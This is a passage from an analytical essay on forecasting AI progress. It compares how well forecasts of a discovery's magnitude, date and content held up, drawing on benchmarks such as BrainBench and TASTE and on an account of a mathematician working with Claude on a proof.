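*TASTE* also differs from the other two tests in that its labels record what experts think of a proposal, and nobody has carried out all the research to see whether they were right. In Wen and colleagues' study, human experts did no better than chance at predicting which idea would win. If experts are equally unreliable about safety research, a model that disagreed with them might be the better judge, but we can't tell from these results.

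All three tests reveal most of the discovery by writing it down for the model. Suppose a model had to find the one abstract that reports the real result among 1,024 by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The real abstract would have to win ten rounds. If the rounds are independent, BrainBench's 81.4 per cent accuracy per round would give it about a 13 per cent chance of winning them all, and 60 per cent accuracy would give it a 0.6 per cent chance. Someone would also first have to write a list that includes the right answer, which nobody can do for a conceptual innovation.

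METR's experience with AI-designed tests shows the difference in practice. The models had to produce the idea themselves, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In the experiments on automated alignment research, agents produced methods that worked, but they could try a great many and keep the best.

Alpöge's letter about the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, is a rare account of how much of a discovery someone had in mind shortly before it was complete. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis, but that proof relies on a quantity called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the setting where they might work again. Claude found the crucial substitute for multiplicity, and its form amazed him.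 The finished argument also used far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. Although he had been working on the proof with Claude for weeks, he had foreseen the approach but not the steps Claude found.

### Comparing the three kinds

Forecasts of magnitude seem to be more accurate than forecasts of content, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because accuracy also varies widely among magnitude forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss almost exactly, while the score Todd predicted was too low by a factor of three. The most accurate forecasts are of quantities that average over a huge number of small events, such as the prediction of billions of tokens, and the least accurate are of results on a single test during a period of fast change.

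We can compare magnitude and occurrence forecasts by how many years early the events came. The panel's figure for METR's 80 per cent horizon was nearly reached about eight months early, and FrontierMath scores were more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. The olympiad gold medal came five to ten years early, the Riemann proof about nine, and the first Millennium problem solved by AI about 28. By this measure, the occurrence forecasts did worse, but they also looked much further ahead. A forecast for the end of this year can't be wrong by 28 years, as a forecast for 2054 can. Nobody seems to have asked the same people both kinds of question over the same period.

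The errors in dating also have little to do with the limit Popper described, which concerns the content of future knowledge, whereas forecasters misjudged how quickly AI was improving at mathematics. Todd explains his 7 per cent in this way, saying that he hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so soon and had overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

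Forecasts of a discovery's content are the hardest to compare with the others. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on BrainBench, and the researchers who ran the experiments already knew the answers, so a score of 81 per cent is less impressive than it looks beside most of the forecasts in the table. The test shows that much of what neuroscientists find follows from what they have already published, but it doesn't measure how well anyone could have written the abstract before the experiment was done.

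To compare forecasts of a discovery's content, date and probability fairly, we would need people to write down their expected answer to an open question in as much detail as they can, along with a date and a probability. The forecasts would then be sealed until somebody settles the question. But anyone who wrote down a full and correct proof would publish it as a discovery instead of sealing it, so the record of content forecasts would contain only the vague ones and the failures.
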